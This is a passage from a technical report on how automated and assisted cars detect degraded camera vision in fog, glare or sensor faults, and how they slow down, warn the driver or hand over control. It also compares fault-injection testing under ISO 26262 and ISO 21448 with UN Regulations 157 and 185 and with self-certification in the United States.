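A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. While the software or the driver reacts, the car covers *vt*, where *v* is its speed and *t* the reaction time. While it brakes, it covers *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the deceleration. The highest safe speed for a visible distance *d* therefore satisfies

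*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *d*, which gives *v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

Suppose fog limits the view to 60 metres and the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the software reacts in 0.5 seconds, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is √(9 + 720) − 3 = 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. If a human has to take over first and needs 2.5 seconds, that speed falls to √(225 + 720) − 15 = 15.7 m/s, or 57 km/h.

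| Visible distance | Limit with a 0.5 s reaction | Limit with a 2.5 s takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 150 m | 142 km/h | 108 km/h |

The difference matters for a supervised system. At 24 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking, so the car hits a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead at full speed. The higher limit is safe only if the software itself reliably detects the obstacle and brakes. A car that may lose sight of a vehicle ahead therefore has to drive at the lower limit.

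On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the two limits for 60 metres fall to 20 and 14 m/s. The visible distance *d* must be the distance at which the detector reliably finds an obstacle, which may be shorter than the visibility in a weather report. When visibility is 100 metres, the haze formula from the orchard experiments leaves 2% of an object's contrast at that distance. A detector that needs 10% would find the object only within 59 metres. NHTSA's question about detection distances in fog and glare is useful because the answers would provide *d*.

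### Slowing, warning and handing over

A car that responds gracefully to poor vision detects that its view has worsened, slows down to match, warns the driver early, and then either hands over control or brings itself to a minimal risk condition. This is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue its trip.

The car has to begin slowing well before visibility becomes critical. Slowing from 30 to 16 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 161 metres. If the car waits until it can see only 60 metres, it has to brake much harder, which is risky with other traffic behind it.

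Delays before the warning add to the driver's reaction time. Suppose fog suddenly closes in with a stationary car 60 metres ahead. The system needs 1 second to recognise the fog and 0.5 seconds to display an alert, and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond. After those 4 seconds, the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², so it can stop in time only if it was travelling at no more than √(576 + 720) − 24 = 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. An alert immediately before a crash, as NHTSA describes, is therefore almost useless at ordinary road speeds.

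During a handover, the car should keep steering and slowing until the driver has taken control. It must also detect whether the driver can respond. Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are especially likely to wear sunglasses in glare, when the car may most need their help. The notes for version 15 claim that monitoring now works more often with hats and sunglasses, but also say it is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

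If nobody takes over, a driverless car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has final responsibility.

### How a car can notice that its view is poor

The simplest degradation detectors calculate statistics from the image. To measure sharpness, for example, software can compare each pixel with its two neighbours:

*x*ᵢ₋₁ − 2*x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁.

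In a row of pixels with the values 60, 60, 60, 160, 160 and 160, the neighbouring pixels at the sharp edge differ by 100. If blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours, the row becomes roughly 60, 60, 93, 127, 160 and 160, and the largest difference falls to about 33. Small differences between neighbouring pixels across a whole frame therefore suggest blur or fog.

But an empty, snow-covered road also looks smooth through a clean lens, which could cause a false alarm. Noise has the opposite effect. Random speckle creates large differences between neighbouring pixels, so a noisy image can be mistaken for a sharp one.

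Learned measures try to separate the quality of an image from its content. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, attach a small extra network to an object detector. Their method has five steps:

1. Take two different clean photographs and damage them in the same way, for instance with the same blur followed by the same compression.
2. Train the extra network to give both photographs similar lists of numbers, called vectors, and to give differently damaged photographs dissimilar ones. The network then has to respond to the damage rather than to the objects in the picture.
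3. Average the vectors of many clean images to obtain a reference.
4. For each new frame, calculate 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the reference. Frames that resemble clean images score near 0, and degraded ones score higher.
5. Choose the alarm threshold on clean images, so that only a set share of them, such as 1%, exceeds it.

Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on COCO photographs with corruptions it had not been trained on. They measured how often it gave a random degraded image a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.

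| Monitor (%) | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' method, on YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Features of ARNIQA, an image-quality network | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Statistics of the detector's internal activity | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Confidence of a detector's boxes | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

The detector's own confidence was close to useless for detecting mild corruption. It can also mislead in thick fog, when the detector may report no boxes at all, because the output is the same whether the road is empty or the camera can't see it.

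The new monitor scored lower on real weather than on synthetic corruptions. On one set of road images, it scored 69% for heavy snow, 77% for dense fog and 79% for heavy rain. Training with simulated weather raised these scores to 72%, 82% and 87%. Results on two other sets varied widely, so a high score on synthetic corruptions does not guarantee that the monitor will detect real fog reliably. The monitor also assesses each frame separately, and a new camera may require a new threshold. Its main limitation is that it measures how far an image departs from clean conditions, which does not show whether the detector has missed someone.

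Comparing sensors gives more direct evidence of a missed object. If radar detects a vehicle 70 metres ahead in three consecutive measurements and the camera detects none, one of them is wrong, and the car has reason to slow down even before it can determine which. Radar can produce false detections, so a single disagreement should not trigger hard braking. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but the same fog or dust degrades them all. When Tesla dropped radar, it lost this independent check and had to rely more on detecting degradation from the images themselves.

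### Measuring delay, misses and false alarms

Noise injection can test a degradation detector because the tester knows when the view worsened. The tester takes a labelled recording of a drive in clear weather, adds fog that thickens from a known frame onward, and runs both the object detector and the degradation detector on it. The tester must decide beforehand how much loss in object detection is acceptable, for example that recall must not fall below 80%.

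If recall falls below 80% three seconds after the fog begins and the alarm sounds at 4.2 seconds, the detection delay is 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 24 m/s travels 29 metres. If no alarm sounds by the end of the recording, the tester counts a missed degradation. An alarm in the original clear recording is a false alarm. When an alarm sounds in light haze while recall is still 90%, the detector has correctly detected the degraded image but warned earlier than necessary, so such cases belong in a separate count.

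The tests should include both gradual and sudden changes, since fog can build up over a minute but glare can appear within a few frames as a car leaves a tunnel.

Reducing false alarms delays real ones. At ten frames per second, a threshold that 1% of clean frames exceed would produce an average of one false alarm every 10 seconds. To reduce these, a designer might require 8 of the last 10 frames to exceed the threshold. If frames were independent, this rule would nearly eliminate false alarms. A degradation that exceeds the threshold in 90% of frames would still trigger an alarm within the first ten frames 93% of the time, but one that exceeds it in 70% of frames would do so only 38% of the time. The rule also delays every alarm by at least 0.7 seconds, the time from the first frame above the threshold to the eighth. Real frames are not independent, because a bright wall or a white lorry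 can fill many in a row, so designers can measure the true false-alarm rate only on long recordings of clear driving.

Even a fairly accurate detector can annoy drivers with false alarms, because poor visibility is rare. If the view is poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, a detector that catches 90% of those minutes gives 90 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 2% of the 9,900 clear minutes, it gives 198 false alarms, more than two thirds of the total. Drivers may learn to ignore such an alert, and a manufacturer may be tempted to make it less intrusive, which reduces the annoyance but also makes correct warnings easier to miss. NHTSA is trying to find out, among other things, whether Tesla removed the chime for this reason.

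### The 2018 experiment on openpilot

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) describes an early experiment that measured both alerts and the danger that followed. It injected faults into openpilot while it followed another car in simulation, starting at 60 mph (97 km/h). The faults affected the radar, the camera and the car's own speed and steering sensors. The paper defined three hazards: getting too close to the car ahead, leaving the lane, and stopping completely when no car was ahead.

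The faults were timed for dangerous situations, such as when the car was already close to the one in front and approaching it. Of 5,640 planned faults, 3,678 took effect.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 914 | 656 |
| No alert | 402 | 1,706 |

The driver would have received no warning in 402 of the 1,316 hazardous cases, or 30.5%. The 656 alerts without a hazard came from runs that contained a real fault, so not all of them are false alarms. To measure false alarms, the team would have needed to count alerts in runs without faults.

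The share of missed hazards also depends on the faults the tester chooses. When the team injected the same faults at random moments and left them active, 877 of 1,634 hazards (54%) occurred without an alert. A manufacturer that quotes a single detection rate should therefore also publish which faults it injected and when.

When alerts did come, they preceded the hazard by an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with an average driver reaction time of 1.8 seconds and conclude that drivers generally have enough time. That is too optimistic for the scenario with the shortest average warning, where a driver would have 0.9 seconds left after reacting. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long reduces speed by about 5 m/s. Some runs also gave less warning than the average, and some drivers react more slowly than average.

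In the experiment, none of openpilot's alerts indicated that the camera image had become hard to interpret. The four kinds that appeared were for a radar that had stopped sending messages, a missing camera result, excessive steering demand and an imminent collision. Simulated rain on the images led to hazards in 93% of cases and blobs of mud or snow in 51%, while fog and blur caused none. These percentages do not describe openpilot's own vision, because its camera software was not public and the team had to substitute a simple lane detector.

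Openpilot also had two estimates of the distance to the car ahead, one from radar and one from the camera, but it relied mainly on radar. When the radar estimate was wrong, the camera estimate did not prevent collisions. A second sensor helps only if the software compares the two estimates and acts when they disagree.

When the radar or camera data disappeared entirely, openpilot displayed an alert and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first. A driver who was looking away would have been in a car that neither steered nor braked. Openpilot has changed greatly since 2018, but it is still a good test to cut off a sensor and check whether the car slows down while it waits for the driver.

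### When stopping is dangerous

Rubaiyat and colleagues were right to count a needless stop as a hazard, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can be hit from behind, especially in fog. Suppose a driver approaching at 25 m/s first sees the stopped car from 60 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that driver hits it at about 19 m/s (68 km/h). If the first car had kept moving at 12 m/s, the driver behind could have slowed down in time.

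Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers, even though cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene, according to Digital Trends. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, which investigators have not confirmed.

Moving out of traffic can also cause harm, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about six metres. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision because it clears the lane, but here the car should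 have stayed where it was.

A minimal risk condition therefore depends on what the car can still perceive and what is around it. In thickening fog, a car that can still see 60 metres should usually slow down, switch on its hazard lights and continue to an exit or a wide shoulder. If mud suddenly covers its only forward camera, it can't safely drive that far, and stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous choice. A car with working radar could at least keep its distance from the vehicle ahead while it looked for a place to stop.

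## What safety standards and vehicle regulations require

Standards and regulations both influence how manufacturers design a car to respond when its perception fails. Standards describe good engineering practice. Following them is mostly voluntary, though customers, courts and regulators may expect it. Regulations are binding, and failing to meet them can keep a car off the market. The table lists the main documents for road vehicles.

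| Document | Edition or status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Hazards that arise without a malfunction |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021, later amended | Automated lane keeping |
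| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force in late 2026 | Automated driving systems in general |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers and suppliers in the United States, cited the 2018 and 2022 editions of the first two standards in comments to NHTSA in February 2026.

### Fault injection in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings combine into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest). Sudden loss of braking at speed would typically rate D. The level determines how strongly the standard recommends fault injection at each stage of testing.

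| Stage | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware integration | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Single software unit | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Software integration | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| System integration | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

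Siemens' *Orchestrating an ISO26262 Fault Campaign* describes fault injection as required for the higher levels. The standard itself uses the weaker term "highly recommended", as does SemiWiki. A company can use another method instead, but it has to explain why that method is adequate.

Testers inject different faults at each stage. To test a single software unit, they might overwrite a variable, change a line of code or corrupt a processor register, according to the standard as quoted in Embitel's *Fault Injection Testing of Safety Critical Automotive Software*. During integration, they corrupt software and hardware components to see whether the safety mechanisms respond. On the complete system, they can interrupt a camera link with a device like the one General Motors built.

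A safety mechanism is a function that detects a fault or keeps it from causing harm, such as a checksum or a duplicated calculation. The test should show that the mechanism detects the fault and brings the system to a safe state before anyone is in danger. If a frozen camera image becomes dangerous after 500 milliseconds, a mechanism that takes 300 milliseconds to detect it and another 250 to start slowing the car is 50 milliseconds too late. The test should count this as a failure even though the mechanism detected the fault.

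### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the safety mechanisms detect or control. If a tester injects 1,000 dangerous faults and the mechanisms detect 990, then

diagnostic coverage = 990/1,000 = 99%.

Siemens' *Orchestrating an efficient ISO 26262 fault campaign* describes how engineers obtain safety metrics by injecting faults into a design. They let the faults propagate, check whether the safety mechanisms work and classify each fault by the outcome. They then use these classifications in calculating the metrics.

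The result of a fault injection test can depend considerably on which faults the testers choose. According to SemiWiki, a logic gate with two inputs has three places to inject a fault, and a modern chip can have more than a million gates. If the signal in each place can be stuck at 0 or at 1, a million such gates have six million possible permanent faults, not counting temporary ones. Testers therefore often run only a sample.

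| How the tester counts | Detected | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous faults, all equally likely | 990 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Each of the ten missed faults is 20 times as likely as any other | 990 | 1,190 | 83% |
| 1,000 more dangerous faults in the control circuits, 600 of them detected | 1,590 | 2,000 | 79.5% |
| 9,000 harmless faults wrongly counted as detected | 9,990 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

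The second row is closest to the definition in ISO 26262, which weights faults by how often they occur. The ten missed faults might all be in a connector that often works loose. The third row shows the effect of adding a part of the chip that the original list left out. This matters for processors that run neural networks, because the simulated defects in NVIDIA's study often came from control circuits and left zeros in place of results. A list of only flipped memory bits would omit these defects.

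The last row shows why the calculation should include only dangerous faults. Most bit flips in a neural network have no harmful effect even without a safety mechanism, so a tester who counted them all as handled by the mechanism could report high coverage even if it did almost nothing.

Coverage determines how many dangerous faults remain undetected. Suppose a chip develops 2,000 faults per billion hours, half of which would be dangerous if nothing detected them. Coverage of 99% leaves ten undetected dangerous faults per billion hours, and coverage of 83% leaves about 170. ISO 26262's target for an ASIL D function is fewer than ten such failures per billion hours from all its hardware together, so this chip alone would miss the target even at 99% coverage.

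The standard also sets a target for the single-point fault metric:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of undetected dangerous faults / rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware).

The targets are 90% for ASIL B, 97% for C and 99% for D. The chip scores 99.5% with the higher coverage, which is enough for D, but about 92% with the lower coverage, which is enough only for B.

If the 1,000 faults are a random sample from a much longer list, the measured coverage is also subject to chance, and ten misses are compatible with a true coverage between about 98.2% and 99.5%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, a tester would need about 1,700 injections with no more than ten misses.

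### When nothing is broken

A detector can misread a noisy image even when its hardware passes all of these tests. The memory holds the correct weights and the circuits multiply them correctly, so a second processor doing the same work produces the same wrong output, and comparing the two reveals no error. This is not a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. Pedestrians missed this way are therefore left out of the calculation of diagnostic coverage, and a computer with 99% coverage can run a detector that misses half of all pedestrians in fog.

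ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in what the designers specified or in what the system can do. A triggering condition, such as fog, turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. A dark jacket against a dark hedge can also be a triggering condition for a detector that has trouble with low contrast.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for possible triggering conditions, for example by studying sensor physics and accident reports, and test the system under those they find. If the risk is too high, they improve the design or restrict where and when the system may drive. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long drives on varied roads. Noise injection is better suited to the known conditions, because a tester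 has to choose a corruption before applying it. A guided search such as FADE's can find unexpected settings or combinations, but only among the faults its designers included.

ISO 21448 leaves manufacturers to define what risk is acceptable and derive test targets from it, rather than specifying how much noise a detector must tolerate. If a manufacturer accepts one dangerous miss due to fog per million hours of driving, and its cars spend 1% of their time in fog, they may have one such miss per 10,000 hours in fog. Showing with 95% confidence that they meet this target would take about 30,000 hours of driving in fog without a dangerous miss, because *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. That is a strong reason to simulate fog, but the simulated hours count only if the simulated fog affects the detector as real fog does.

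ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the approach of both ISO standards to components that learn from examples, such as neural networks. Developers derive safety requirements for the network, which can include robustness to particular changes in its input. They also have to show that the training and test data suit the conditions in which the car will drive. They then combine the test results and other evidence in an assurance argument. A graph of recall against fog severity can support this argument, but the developers also have to explain why the chosen fog levels represent conditions on the roads the car will use.

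UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, each supported by reasons and evidence. For example, a company might claim that its car does not hit pedestrians in fog because it slows down as its detection range shrinks. The evidence would include detection distances at several levels of visibility, the delay before the car detects the fog, and braking test results. UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set pass/fail criteria for driving performance. Its principal author, Philip Koopman, also worked on the 2018 study of person detectors.

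All three documents also cover what happens after performance degrades. Under ISO 21448, a developer can reduce risk by limiting a function, for example by lowering its maximum speed in rain. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safeguards outside the network, such as monitors that check its output. A safety case under UL 4600 has to explain how the vehicle stays safe when part of it fails or when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. That part of the safety case could follow the steps of a graceful response to poor vision, from detecting the problem to handing over control or stopping.

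A newer document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, brings this guidance together for Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over driving, and Level 4 systems, which do not depend on a person to do so. It covers design, testing and activities after deployment, but exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published.

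### What UN Regulation 157 tests

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157 applies this procedure to automated lane keeping, which drives a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver remains available to take over. An amendment raised the regulation's original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those due for further amendment in June 2026.

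For a system limited to 60 km/h, the regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. By the stopping formula, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops from 60 km/h in about 31 metres. If it had to wait 2.5 seconds for a driver to take over, it would need about 65 metres, so the minimum range is enough only if the car brakes by itself.

The system must also detect when environmental conditions reduce its detection range and respond by refusing to switch on, handing control back to the driver or slowing down. Manufacturers must show that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required level, and that a single perception error does not cause a dangerous event even when no part has failed. This last requirement covers misread images, which ISO 26262 does not.

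When the system can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system starts to bring the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt and with braking of no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in those ten seconds, so its sensors must still work well enough for the system to drive that distance after the prompt. After a severe failure, the system may begin the stop at once.

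Approval under Regulation 157 includes a simple form of fault injection. The approval authority feeds false output signals into the system to simulate a failure inside a unit and observes the reaction. It must do this for at least one unit but is not allowed to test several simultaneous failures. The check can confirm that a safety mechanism described in the manufacturer's documents exists and works. Because testing one unit is enough, the check provides little evidence of diagnostic coverage. It also cannot reveal an interaction between faults in two sensors, like the one Focals Conv apparently showed.

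### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The same requirements exist in two versions because two groups of countries use different treaties. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks, while a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China does not.

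The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, was not yet binding in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will be adopted and take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than one fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months of the notice. That many objections seem unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and supported the regulation unanimously. The version for the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, already exists, but each country has to write it into its own law.

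The rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to objects that matter for driving and, if it can't avoid a collision, to try to make it less severe, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Uber's software in Tempe would have had difficulty meeting the last requirement, because it planned only gentle braking once hard braking could no longer prevent the impact.

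Sidley points out that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. A system that can't detect pedestrians in thick fog has to slow down or stop driving there, but the rules don't say at what visibility. They are less specific than Regulation 157, which sets a figure of 46 metres. A representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

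AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two responses to a failure. Some systems rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to drive when asked. These systems must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and if nobody takes over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for roughly what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Systems without a fallback user must manage failures on their own.

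Manufacturers must support their safety case with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads, and must show that the simulations are credible. A company that used simulated fog as evidence would presumably have to show that a detector reacts to it much as it does to real fog, and few of the robustness benchmarks have been checked this way. An authority may then run its own confirmatory tests. In its comments on the global version, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that each country can choose whether to run these tests and that the draft does not define their scenarios precisely. An authority could cover a camera or disconnect a LiDAR, but a manufacturer cannot tell in advance whether it will.

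The rules also require vehicles to record data around safety-related events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment made images mandatory from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. Investigators could use these images to check whether glare or dirt had obscured the view, which is often hard to establish after a crash.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside if the fallback user does not take over, or to stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside too dangerous.

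The new UN rules do not cover driver-assistance systems such as the one in the Tesla investigation. A separate UN regulation covers these systems and leaves the driver responsible at all times, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, without type approval from a regulator. NHTSA can investigate later and seek a recall if it finds a defect. The law requires the standards to be objective and measurable so that a manufacturer can determine whether its vehicle complies. None of the standards includes a test that adds fog to a camera image or injects a fault into a perception computer.

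A company in the United States can therefore put an automated system on the road without first showing a federal authority how the system performs with degraded sensors, although some states require permits. The company still has good reasons to test, including the cost of a recall and its liability for crashes, but outsiders may learn about a weakness only after vehicles are in use. Under type approval, an authority looks for such weaknesses beforehand, though what it finds depends on how well it understands the system and how many faults it tests.

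The June vote did not change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the new rules into its own system. A country that decides it cannot must give the UN forum its reasons in writing. The Alliance supports the global regulation but opposes a review of safety cases before deployment, which it regards as de facto type approval. It suggests that NHTSA could instead audit manufacturers' documents and concentrate on monitoring vehicles after deployment.

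### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation guidance calls for comparable tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Applicants following it have to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and show that small changes to its input do not cause large changes in its output. They also test how it behaves in adverse conditions and plan how to monitor it in service. For a camera system that helps pilots find a runway, this could mean measuring the position error as simulated haze thickens. The paper is not legally binding and leaves the acceptable error to be settled for each application. An aircraft on approach cannot stop when its camera fails, as a road vehicle often can, so it needs another way to navigate.

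### Should noise tests have a pass mark?

A regulator could set a pass mark for noise, such as requiring a detector to find 80% of pedestrians at fog level 3. Supporters of fixed criteria argue that manufacturers need to know when they have tested enough and that authorities need a result they can check. The Alliance makes this argument in general terms but proposes no figure for fog or noise. It wants measurable criteria for defined scenarios and complains that the UN draft does not specify how many scenarios are "sufficient", which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". It adds that rules about a company's internal processes do not guarantee any minimum level of safety.

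The Alliance has a commercial interest in lighter obligations, and it also asks for flexibility in how companies meet the rules. But its point about processes is sound, since a well-organised company can still build a poor detector. The Alliance doubts that any country has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN draft proposes. If it is right, assessors could approve a weak safety argument because the documentation is impressive.

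The main objection to a pass mark is that companies will train for the test. RoboDistill's image network, for instance, was pretrained on the benchmark's own corruptions. A manufacturer whose sales depended on such a score would have a much stronger reason to do this than a research group.

A single pass mark can also favor the wrong design. Of the two hypothetical detectors introduced at the start, A's detection rate falls gradually, while B's drops sharply after level 3. If the mark is 80% at level 3, B passes with 88% and A fails with 62%, even though B finds only 26% of pedestrians at level 4. If the mark is 50% at level 4, A passes and B fails. The result depends on the level chosen, and researchers have not yet established what "level 3" corresponds to on a real road.

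NHTSA has acknowledged, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist". This favours a safety case for now, because a manufacturer can explain how its car copes with fog without waiting for an agreed scale. The weakness is that the manufacturer also selects the evidence. Reviewers can reduce this problem by testing with corruptions they have not disclosed and asking for results at every severity level instead of an average.

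China is partly combining the two approaches. Its new standard adds standardised test scenarios and clearer minimum requirements to the methods in the UN rules, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). The article appeared in Chinese state media and gives no thresholds for noise or fog.

A pass mark would be harder to game if it applied to the car's behaviour instead of its detector's score. A regulator could require that a car never drive faster than it can stop within the distance at which it detects 99% of pedestrians. If fog reduced that distance to 40 metres, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² could drive at up to 69 km/h. A manufacturer could comply by improving the detector or lowering the car's speed. The limit would be in metres, as in Regulation 157, so it would not depend on a scale of fog levels.

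Such a rule could cover only a few conditions. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a miss. That is feasible for a dummy pedestrian in a fog chamber, but repeating it for 27 corruptions at five levels each would take 40,500 trials. For most conditions, a regulator would still have to rely on the manufacturer's argument that its tests are representative.
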